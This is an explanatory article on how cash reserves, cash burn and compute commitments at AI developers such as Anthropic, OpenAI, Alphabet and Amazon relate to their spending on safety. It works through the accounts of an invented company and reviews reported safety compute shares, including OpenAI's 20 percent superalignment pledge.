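# Cash reserves, cash burn and spending on AI safety

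## What are financial slack and safety spending?

Financial slack is the money a company has, or can readily raise, beyond what its current plans and obligations require. An AI developer's safety spending is the cost of finding and reducing the dangers of its models. This includes staff, computing power, outside services and the revenue the company gives up when it delays or limits a model.

Some AI developers are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and have other big businesses that can pay for their AI work. American examples are Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Standalone labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have no older business to fund them and have had to raise money from investors. This difference may matter for safety, because safety work costs money and brings in little revenue of its own. There are two rival views of how it matters.

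One view is that slack protects safety spending, because a company with more money than it needs has no reason to cut it. When a product fails or investors turn cautious, such a company can draw on its reserves instead of cutting its safety team. It can also afford to delay a model for a month while testers examine it. If this is right, the companies to worry about are those running out of money.

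The other answer is that capital spending and investor expectations put pressure on safety however rich the company is. A company that has ordered many chips needs revenue from them soon, and a delay for safety postpones that revenue. Shareholders punish disappointing results at rich companies too. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) describes a fall in Alphabet's share price in October 2026. Pleasing investors may also affect how a company talks about safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, and judged that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". This is one reader's judgement of the wording, and a company could write cautiously for investors while spending freely on safety.

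The two answers disagree most about a company that has both large reserves and heavy commitments. If slack matters most, its safety budget should hold steady for as long as the reserves last, but if commitments and expectations matter more, the budget should come under pressure while the company still has plenty of money. Testing this requires separating profit, cash flow and reserves, because one can be strong while another is weak at the same company.

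### The accounts of an invented company

Take Larkspur, an invented AI developer. The table gives its accounts for one year and leaves out tax and interest.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue, all received in cash | 100 |
| Operating costs, all paid in cash | 70 |
| Safety spending within those operating costs | 7 |
| Capital expenditure on chips and a data centre | 90 |
| Cash reserves at the end of the year | 180 |
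| Unused bank credit | 50 |
| Compute commitment, starting next year | 200 (40 a year for five years) |

Companies report profit and cash on separate statements. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares to the public, explains in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) that an income statement can show whether a company made a profit, and a cash flow statement can show whether it generated cash.

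Cash comes first here. Larkspur's ordinary business took in $100 million and paid out $70 million, so its cash from operations was $30 million. Capital expenditure means spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and it came to $90 million. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure:

30 − 90 = −$60 million

Cash burn is the rate at which a company with negative free cash flow uses up its cash. Larkspur burns $60 million a year, or $5 million a month, which is how people often quote the rate (SEC, 2024). Cash reserves are cash plus securities that a company can quickly turn into cash. Dividing them by the burn gives the runway, the time that the money will last without new funding. BDC, the Canadian development bank, gives the same formula in *Cash runway*, a definition for young companies. Larkspur has reserves of $180 million, so its runway is 180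 ÷ 60, or three years.

That figure is too optimistic because it leaves out the compute commitment. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Larkspur's commitment requires it to pay $40 million a year from next year. If its revenue, other costs and building programme stay the same, the burn will rise to $100 million a year and the runway will shrink to 1.8 years. An extra $40 million in annual sales, at no extra cost, would bring the burn back to $60 million, so a company that signs such a commitment is in effect relying on its revenue to grow.

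The commitment also means that Larkspur could no longer stop burning cash just by halting construction. If it stopped building without the contract, it would take in $30 million a year more than it spent and could carry on indefinitely. With the contract, it would still burn $10 million a year. Managers can usually postpone a data centre they have not yet ordered, but they cannot postpone a payment they have promised. Real commitments can be much larger. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of compute that the company largely could not cancel.

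Free cash flow needs careful interpretation even when it is positive. Deloitte's *Presentation of Free Cash Flow*, a page of accounting guidance, reproduces a warning from the SEC that the measure has no uniform definition. The SEC also tells companies not to imply that free cash flow is money they can spend as they like, since many have debt payments or other unavoidable expenses that the calculation does not deduct. A company with $20 million of free cash flow and a $30 million loan to repay has nothing left over for a larger safety team unless it uses reserves or borrows again.

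### Profit without cash, and loss without spending

Larkspur burned $60 million but can still report a profit for the same year because of depreciation. Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years the company uses it, rather than charging it all to the year of purchase. If Larkspur's new equipment lasts six years, the year's income statement includes a sixth of the $90 million, or $15 million. Profit is then $100 million − $70 million − $15 million = $15 million. The same pattern occurs at a much larger scale. Alphabet had a profit of $26.2 billion and a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

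The gap between Larkspur's profit and its cash flow closes with time. Leaving aside the compute commitment, if Larkspur buys another $90 million of equipment every year while its revenue and operating costs stay flat, it has two batches to depreciate in the second year. The charge is then $30 million and the profit is zero. By the sixth year the charge has reached $90 million, and Larkspur reports a loss of $60 million, the same amount of cash it has burned each year. A profit during heavy capital spending is therefore partly a matter of timing. To stay profitable, the company has to raise its revenue before the growing depreciation charge erases the profit, and this is one way capital spending could put pressure on a company that looks healthy.

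The reverse case is a huge loss that costs no cash. Suppose that some years ago Larkspur borrowed $50 million by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes convert into a tenth of the company, which was worth $50 million at the time because investors valued Larkspur at $500 million. Now a successful model lifts the valuation to $3.5 billion, and the notes are worth about $350 million. Larkspur's obligation to its noteholders has grown by $300 million, and the accounts record the increase as a charge, which turns the year's profit of $15 million into a loss of $285 million.

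Nobody has paid anyone $300 million. The SEC's *Anatomy of a statement of cash flows* describes the usual way of getting from profit or loss back to cash, which is to start with net income and reverse whatever did not affect cash. For Larkspur this means adding back the charge on the notes and the depreciation:

−285 + 300 + 15 = $30 million

Cash from operations is still $30 million. The loss reflects the noteholders' larger claim on the company, which matters to the existing owners, but it doesn't reduce the money available to spend. Most of Anthropic's reported loss for the first half of 2026 was of this type. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss to a charge on convertible notes, in a period when the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Conversely, an investor can book a gain without receiving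 any money. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, primarily from its investments in Anthropic.

A company's cash reserves, free cash flow and financial commitments are a better guide than its headline profit or loss to whether it can keep paying its safety staff.

### Money in the bank, credit and spare capacity

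Slack is the part of a company's reserves that remains after its plans and obligations. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, a meta-analysis of management research, describes slack as resources that a firm can easily redeploy, as opposed to those it has committed. Larkspur has $180 million in the bank. It plans to spend $100 million over the next year, which leaves $80 million of slack. Over the next two years it plans to spend $200 million in total, which leaves a shortfall of $20 million. Two honest analysts can therefore disagree about how much slack a company has just because they look different distances ahead.

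Money in the bank is the most dependable form of slack, because the company needs nobody's permission to use it. Unused borrowing capacity is the next most dependable. Larkspur's bank has agreed to lend it $50 million on request, which turns the two-year shortfall into $30 million of slack. A large group with steady profits can often borrow far more than it holds in cash, so counting only its cash reserves understates its slack.

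Credit and cash are not interchangeable. Acharya, Almeida and Campello (2005), in *Is Cash Negative Debt?*, modelled firms that have trouble raising money. In their model, saving cash protects such a firm against a future shortfall of income, while paying down debt increases its capacity to borrow and is the better way to fund investment when cash flow is high. If the worry is that a company will cut safety work in a downturn, its cash matters more than its credit, because lenders may well become reluctant to lend in the same months that its revenue falls.

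A company faces a financing constraint when it cannot raise money for projects it considers worthwhile, or can do so only at a high price. The economists Myers and Majluf (1984), who counted both cash and the ability to issue safe debt as financial slack, showed how this constraint makes slack valuable. In their model, a firm with ample slack takes up every project worth more than it costs, but without slack it passes up some of them.

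Slack can also be spare resources already inside the organisation, such as engineers with free afternoons or chips that stand idle overnight. Suzuki calls this "absorbed" slack, separates it from "unabsorbed" slack, which a firm has not yet put to any use, and argues that the two affect innovation differently. Absorbed slack does not show up in the cash balance and can move in the opposite direction. If Larkspur's customers use its service less than it expected, the company has less money and more idle chips. Its compute commitment could add to the surplus, since it must pay for the capacity anyway. Safety researchers at such a company might find computing time easier to get while their hiring budget is frozen.

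Managers have some say in how much slack they keep. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* describes this as often a strategic decision, in which managers weigh the inefficiency of too much slack against the constrained choices that come with too little. A company may therefore have little slack because it is poor, or because its managers chose to spend everything they could raise on growth.

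### What safety costs

Of Larkspur's $7 million in safety spending, $4 million went to salaries and outside testers and $3 million to rented computing time. The safety share is safety spending as a fraction of a total, which has to be stated because the share varies so much with it. Larkspur's $7 million is 10 percent of its operating costs and a little over 4 percent of all the cash it paid out, including capital expenditure.

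Cash can pay for salaries and services directly. A company with more money can hire more safety researchers or commission another outside test, limited by the number of qualified people and the time it takes to recruit them. Financial slack should protect this part of safety spending best.

Compute is different because there may be none to buy. Chip suppliers have long order books and data centres take time to build, so a developer may have to make do with its existing capacity for months. A safety experiment then competes for machines with paying customers and the training of the next model. If Larkspur runs the experiment on chips it already owns, the extra cash cost is little more than the electricity, but the main loss is the other work those chips would have done. A very rich company can therefore be short of compute, and its safety team can be denied machine time even while its cash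 reserves grow.

Delaying a release can lose a company revenue and market position. Suppose Larkspur holds back a new model for a month of further tests and loses the $5 million the model would have brought in. That lost revenue also counts as safety spending, although no invoice records it, and it raises the year's total from $7 million to $12 million. Reserves help absorb the loss, which is only about 18 days of next year's burn, but they cannot bring back customers who went to a rival in the meantime. Some of what Anthropic told investors fits this pattern. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company has $131 billion on hand and will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but it wants the other measures in "Pacing the Frontier" to apply across the industry or not at all. Lack of cash cannot explain that condition, but fear of losing ground might, as might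 a belief that one company's slowing down would achieve little while the others carried on.

A safety budget may be easy to cut because its benefits are uncertain and come late. A company that skips a round of tests may see nothing go wrong for years. Part of the benefit also goes to outsiders, who would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model but do not pay the company to prevent it. The company still gets some of the benefit itself. For example, Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that employees, many of whom joined for the safety mission, could lose morale or leave if they came to feel that the company was not living up to it.

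Cutting the safety budget would save Larkspur little money, even though the budget is easy to cut. If the company abolished all $7 million of its safety spending, next year's burn would fall from $100 million to $93 million and its runway would lengthen by about seven weeks. Postponing a tenth of its capital expenditure would save more. Releasing the new model without the extra month of tests would bring in $5 million at once, nearly three quarters of the annual safety budget. With figures like these, a company under financial pressure has more to gain from shortening its tests than from dismissing the people who run them.

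## How much money do the AI developers have?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish their results every quarter. Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its share offering. OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders know about its finances mostly from presentations to investors and from people who have seen the figures. The table compares the six companies over the periods for which each has figures.

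| Developer | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion (third quarter of 2026) | About $220 billion (forecast for 2026) | Retail and cloud computing |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion (third quarter) | $195–205 billion (forecast for 2026) | Advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion (third quarter) | $135–145 billion (forecast for 2026) | Advertising |
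| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion (third quarter) | About $170 billion (forecast for 2026) | Software and cloud computing |
| Anthropic | About +$3.4 billion (first half of 2026) | $0.5 billion (first half) | Investors, and increasingly customers |
| OpenAI | −$45 billion (expected for 2026) | No published accounts | Investors |

### The hyperscalers' shortfall

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. Microsoft had money left over, but the four together still fell about $26 billion short, mainly because of construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by the four in that quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow over the last twelve months was still positive, at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

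Some of Alphabet's shortfall came from unusual payments. The company told investors that it had paid a fine to the European Commission and bought inventory for the systems it sells with its own AI chips, known as TPUs. Meta had unusual litigation costs in the same quarter. These items matter less than capital expenditure, which at Alphabet rose from about $24 billion to $51.4 billion in a year. If it had stayed at last year's level, Alphabet would have had about $18 billion left over even after paying the fine.

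The older businesses bring in a lot of cash. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion after $51.4 billion of capital expenditure, so its operations must have produced about $42 billion of cash in three months. The same calculation gives about $33 billion for Meta. Alphabet could have avoided a shortfall that quarter by cutting its capital expenditure by 18 percent, Meta by 6 percent, and Amazon by a little over 40 percent. A company with that much cash coming in can usually borrow as well, so a few quarters of negative free cash flow do not endanger its payroll.

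None of the four plans to build less. Their forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion, compared with about $640 billion in January. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Alphabet did not change its forecast, which leaves $63–73 billion to spend in the last quarter. If its operations bring in another $42 billion, its free cash flow for that quarter will be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion. Alphabet and Amazon have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a trillion dollars between them.

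Capital expenditure also leaves out some of what the hyperscalers have agreed to pay. Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Meta's share of the cost is about $8 billion, and other investors put up the rest. Meta will pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. This works much like borrowing, because Meta gets the use of the buildings and pays for most of them later.

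Alphabet's commitments are far larger. At the end of September it had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The total, $1.08 trillion, is more than six times the cash its operations would produce in a year at the third-quarter rate. Alphabet can spread these payments over several years, and some will replace costs it already pays. Even so, it has much less freedom to stop spending than its profits suggest.

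### Anthropic's losses and its cash

Anthropic has reported a very large net loss, a small operating loss, a healthy adjusted margin and a positive cash flow within nine months. These results are compatible because each leaves out different costs.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before items such as interest, tax and changes in the value of debts. Anthropic's net loss for the same period was $80.7 billion, of which the operating loss was less than one percent. The charge on its convertible notes made up $72.4 billion, and other items outside its operations made up roughly $7.6 billion.

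Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. The donation charge did not use any cash in the quarter.

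For the same three months Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains as the margin without the donation charge and without stock-based pay, meaning wages paid in shares. On revenue of $17.0 billion, a 15 percent margin is a profit of about $2.5 billion. The steps from the reported loss are:

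−0.6 + 2.0 (donation charge) + 1.1 (stock-based pay) = $2.5 billion

The $1.1 billion is inferred from the other figures. Stock-based pay is a real cost to existing shareholders because it reduces their share of the company, so the adjusted margin makes the business look better for them than it is. The adjusted margin is a fairer guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. It still includes the cost of expensive short-term compute, which is the main reason the margin fell from 19 percent in the second quarter.

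Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese news item on the prospectus. The first half accounted for $3.9 billion, so the third quarter must have added about $2.7 billion, despite the operating loss. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half, so its free cash flow for that period was about $3.4 billion.

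Anthropic's capital expenditure is low because it rents nearly all of the enormous amount of equipment it uses. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) describes how landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies pay for the buildings and machines and then charge Anthropic to use them. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half, or 55 percent of revenue, compared with 160 percent in 2025. Comparing free cash flow alone makes a lab that rents look too strong next to a hyperscaler that builds its own data centres. Building makes the hyperscaler's free cash flow negative at once but saves it rent later, while the lab owes rent for years.

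At the end of September Anthropic held reserves of $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. It could also borrow up to $14.8 billion from banks. Most of the reserves came from investors, and most arrived recently. Investors put in $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. In May Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised by October, which implies that Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned since its founding.

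Then it went public. Anthropic (2026) reports that its November offering brought in $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. The offering would have raised $81.3 billion without the extra shares that the underwriters, the banks that arranged the sale, had an option to buy. Seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares directly: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC. Adding the new money to the September reserves gives

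131.9 + 91.6 + 26.0 = $249.5 billion

before fees and before anything Anthropic has earned or spent since September.

The ease of the sale is a sign of financial slack. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still described a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth at most $64.4 billion before the underwriters' option. Three days later, the company had sold more shares than that, at $83 each. Investors might not be as generous in a downturn, but Anthropic would keep the money they have already paid.

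### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $265.6 billion to $900.9 billion, though all appeared within about two months. They differ because they cover different kinds of contract at different dates.

The lowest figure, $265.6 billion, covers fixed or minimum purchases that Anthropic had agreed to by 30 June 2026. It omits $321.4 billion in leases that the company had signed by then but that had not yet started. Both amounts were much smaller at the end of 2025, when the purchases came to $54.6 billion and the leases to about $50 billion.

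*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a figure of $417 billion, which it describes as future leases of compute and infrastructure. The figure therefore covers mainly leases, and it is higher than $321.4 billion probably because it includes some leases that had begun or that the company signed after June.

The estimate of roughly $800 billion, which Mowshowitz uses, adds purchases, leases and later deals together. Anthropic signed or amended agreements worth about $245 billion between the end of June and its October filing. Simple addition gives

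265.6 + 321.4 + 245 = $832 billion

but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so the true sum was somewhat lower. Two other totals come from narrower or earlier counts. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carries a Reuters report on the confidential draft of the prospectus, which listed spending with six partners over a decade. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives an upper figure for compute from the October version.

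In November Anthropic put its total commitments for purchases and leases, including those signed after September, at $895.4 billion, then raised this to $900.9 billion a week later. This is the best figure to compare with Alphabet's, because Anthropic combined the categories itself. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments.

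Anthropic has signed compute contracts for a much larger business than it has now. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all the rest of the $900.9 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate ($67.8 billion) and about four times Anthropic's annual compute and infrastructure costs at the pace of the first half.

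If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. With the $249.5 billion from its reserves and the share sale, it would have about $538 billion. Paying the commitments would leave $86 billion for everything else, including staff, which would cost about $69 billion at the first half's rate. On these rough figures, Anthropic could survive four years without growth, but it would reach 2031 with little money and another $449 billion to pay. The calculation leaves out interest, tax and any compute beyond the contracts.

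Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company had to arrange capacity years before it knew what revenue the capacity would bring. He said it planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he expected it to beat about nine times out of ten. That is cautious if the forecasts behind it are good, but outsiders cannot check them, and the company's commitments have grown several times over since then.

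Anthropic has some flexibility in its spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes to three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is due the most, at $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon with $110.0 billion and Microsoft with $44.9 billion. But Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, so if a data centre is delayed, the payments are too. For its own dedicated sites, the company says that it secures the buildings early and delays the larger investment in chips. If demand disappoints, it may be able to order fewer chips, but it will still owe rent on the buildings. Some of its arrangements for power and data centres run for 20 years, and some require it to pay for fuel with no cap on the price.

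### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI reportedly had reserves of $73 billion in March 2026, after burning $3.7 billion in the first quarter. At that rate its money would last

73 ÷ 3.7 = 19.7 quarters

or almost five years. A safety researcher who joined the company that spring could have looked at those two numbers and concluded that her job was secure until about 2031.

The burn then rose sharply. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. If $3.7 billion of the $45 billion went in the first quarter, the other nine months of the year must account for $41.3 billion. That is $13.8 billion a quarter, nearly four times the earlier rate. The March reserves would shrink by the end of 2026 to

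73 − 41.3 = $31.7 billion

and at $40 billion a year this would last another nine and a half months, until about October 2027. Counted from March 2026, the runway is about a year and a half instead of almost five years.

Neither calculation includes anything OpenAI has borrowed, anything investors have paid in since March (including any instalments of earlier funding rounds), or the round it is now trying to close. OpenAI has reportedly cut its target for that round to $20 billion, which would pay for six more months at the 2027 rate, until about April 2028. The October 2027 date therefore shows how much OpenAI depends on raising money, and is not a forecast that it will run out then.

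The calculation could also overstate how long the money would last, since the $40 billion burn for 2027 assumes revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue reached only four-fifths of that target and costs stayed the same, the burn would be $61 billion and the $31.7 billion would last about six months. OpenAI could respond by cutting costs, and some costs, such as the compute used to answer customers' questions, would fall anyway if there were fewer customers. Contracts for compute would limit how far total costs could fall.

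OpenAI will need much more outside money over a longer period. In a July presentation, it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds and OpenAI burns $85 billion in the first two years, it will burn an average of about $64 billion a year in the last three. The March reserves and the $20 billion round would together cover about a third of the total.

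Most of the burn seems to come from running the business. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. It therefore had $2.35 of operating costs for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic had $1.03. OpenAI lost more from its operations that quarter than Anthropic had lost in its history. Halting data centre construction would not close the gap between OpenAI's costs and revenue, because the costs include the staff and computing power it uses every day.

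Raising money is also getting harder for OpenAI. It has given investors more time to join the $20 billion round, which would value it at $1.25 trillion. It plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, and lenders charge unrated borrowers more. Some investors think it may have to go public at a lower valuation than it now wants. OpenAI may still get all the money it needs, but at a high price. It is closer to being limited by financing than any of the other five companies.

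### Rich groups and cash-burning labs

SpaceX doesn't fit well into either of the two old categories. It owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, but also has rocket and satellite internet businesses, so xAI is not a standalone lab. Yet SpaceX also turned to investors, raising $75.0 billion in its June 2026 share offering, or $86.25 billion with the underwriters' option, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The $75.0 billion would cover about 20 months of OpenAI's cash burn at the 2026 rate, but it is less than two-thirds of what Anthropic received five months later.

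On free cash flow alone, the old contrast between hyperscalers with cash to spare and labs that are running out has partly reversed, and four of the six companies in the table do not fit it. Amazon's shortfall in the third quarter was more than twice OpenAI's average for the last nine months of the year, while Anthropic took in more than it spent.

The developers would still fare differently if investors stopped funding them. Alphabet and Meta could bring their spending in line with their income by building somewhat less, and Amazon by building much less. Existing contracts would slow these cuts, but their older businesses would keep earning money in the meantime. OpenAI would have to cut its daily operations within months or find new revenue. Anthropic could continue for years on money investors have already provided, but its position after 2030 depends on growth. Its ability to fund a safety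 budget is therefore comparable to that of the rich companies over the next year or two, but closer to OpenAI's over ten years, since neither has an older business that could pay for its commitments if demand for AI fell short.

The risks to the groups and the labs are linked. Anthropic's minimum payments of $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are revenue that those companies expect to receive, and all three have invested in Anthropic. A fall in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's ability to pay, the value of the hyperscalers' shares in it and the use of the data centres they built for it. The hyperscalers' advertising, retail and software businesses would offset some of the damage. But a hyperscaler's financial slack is likely to shrink at the same time as a lab's, so it is weaker insurance than its size suggests.

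## How much do AI developers spend on safety?

AI developers publish very little about how much they spend on safety, which makes it hard to tell whether financial slack protects that spending. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. Alphabet's research costs, for example, combine the pay of people who test AI models for dangers with the pay of people who improve its search engine.

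Anthropic has more reason than most developers to publish its safety spending. The cover of its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty does not set an amount to spend on safety, and Anthropic does not manage its compute in a way that would readily show how much goes to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the prospectus that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

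The developers also have safety frameworks, in which they set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. These generally deal with procedures, not money. The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026. Gan notes that it provides for monitoring, auditors and board oversight but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

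### Anthropic's 6 percent

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which was meant to show outsiders how fast AI is developing inside the company. It proposes three measurements, including how a lab divides its compute. Safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Counting only the research that AI drove, the share was about 12 percent.

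Anthropic considers 6 percent a cautious estimate because it left out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute for its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses of a model. It also points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A company could have a tenth of its researchers working on safety and meet their needs with a few percent of its chips.

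However, as Gan points out, the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The safety share would have been lower than usual if a large training run filled the chips that week, and higher if one had just finished. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor measurements like this one, which would help with the labels.

The share gives a rough idea of the money involved. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If half of that paid for research, and safety took 6 percent of the research compute throughout, then safety compute cost

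8.9 × 0.5 × 0.06 = $0.27 billion

Even if all the compute had gone to research, the result would be only $0.53 billion. That excludes the cost of safety staff, outside testers, classifiers and delayed releases. Anthropic's reserves at the end of September were about 250 times the higher figure, so a shortage of cash cannot explain why safety got 6 percent of research compute instead of 12. The reason might be a shortage of chips or of researchers with good uses for them, or the company may have preferred to spend the compute on better models.

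### Compute that does not serve paying customers

In his paper, Gan uses the financial statements in Anthropic's prospectus to calculate that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 62 percent and then at least 73 percent, covers all other uses of compute, so it is not a measure of safety spending.

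Most of that was probably not safety work. It includes training new models, other research, employees' own use of Claude and free users' requests. It also includes some safety research, but the accounts do not list this separately. Two labs could each use 73 percent of their compute for things other than serving paying customers, with one devoting a thirtieth of this to safety and the other a third. The rise from 62 to 73 percent could likewise come from more safety research, bigger training runs or more free users. Nor is the figure an upper limit on safety spending, since a classifier that screens a paying customer's requests may well count as a cost of serving that customer. Gan uses the figure to ask whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

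Safety's share of a developer's compute also depends on how the developer divides compute between research and serving customers. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to safety is unknown. If it had been a hypothetical 6 percent in both years, safety's share of all compute would have fallen from 4.5 to 3 percent without any change in research priorities.

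### Twice the budget and half the share

Growth has a similar effect. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure between April and June 2025, and four times as much, $5.56 billion, in the same months of 2026. Suppose safety took 10 percent of the first amount and 5 percent of the second:

1.39 × 0.10 = $0.139 billion

5.56 × 0.05 = $0.278 billion

The safety budget has doubled, but its share of the company's spending has halved. The company could announce the increase and a critic could complain about the smaller share, and both would be telling the truth.

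Whether the share of a company's spending that goes to safety matters more than the amount depends on the work. If larger models need more testing, roughly in proportion to the compute used to train them, a safety team with a falling share of spending is falling behind. But some projects, such as developing a new method for detecting deception in a model, cost about the same however large the company is, so the amount matters more for them.

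In a downturn, safety spending can fall even as its share of the total rises. If the company halves its quarterly compute spending to $2.78 billion and cuts safety compute from $278 million to $200 million, the safety share rises from 5 percent to 7.2 percent, but the team loses more than a quarter of its computing budget. A promise to keep the share at 5 percent would not prevent this cut.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

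In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence, over four years. This means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to do what people intend. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all its compute, including what it bought later. For example, a hypothetical company that makes the same pledge when it has secured 100 million chip-hours must give 20 million of them to safety work. It delivers these in four equal parts while it keeps buying compute and its total use doubles every year.

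| Year of the pledge | Total use (million chip-hours) | Safety use (million chip-hours) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% |

The company has kept its word, but safety never got 20 percent of its compute in any year.

Quartz relays one person's account that OpenAI never established whether its compute pledge meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. The first reading would give safety four times as much compute as the second.

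The Superalignment team reportedly got far less compute than it expected, on either reading of the commitment. Around half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total compute never came close to the 20 percent. OpenAI had disbanded the team the week before Fortune's report. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

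A share of 1 or 2 percent would not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, as the last row of the table shows. The team also existed for less than one of the pledge's four years, so OpenAI could in principle have delivered most of the compute later. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because although a new team may be unable to use much compute at first, this one asked for more and was refused. Anonymous sources described the refusals, and the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

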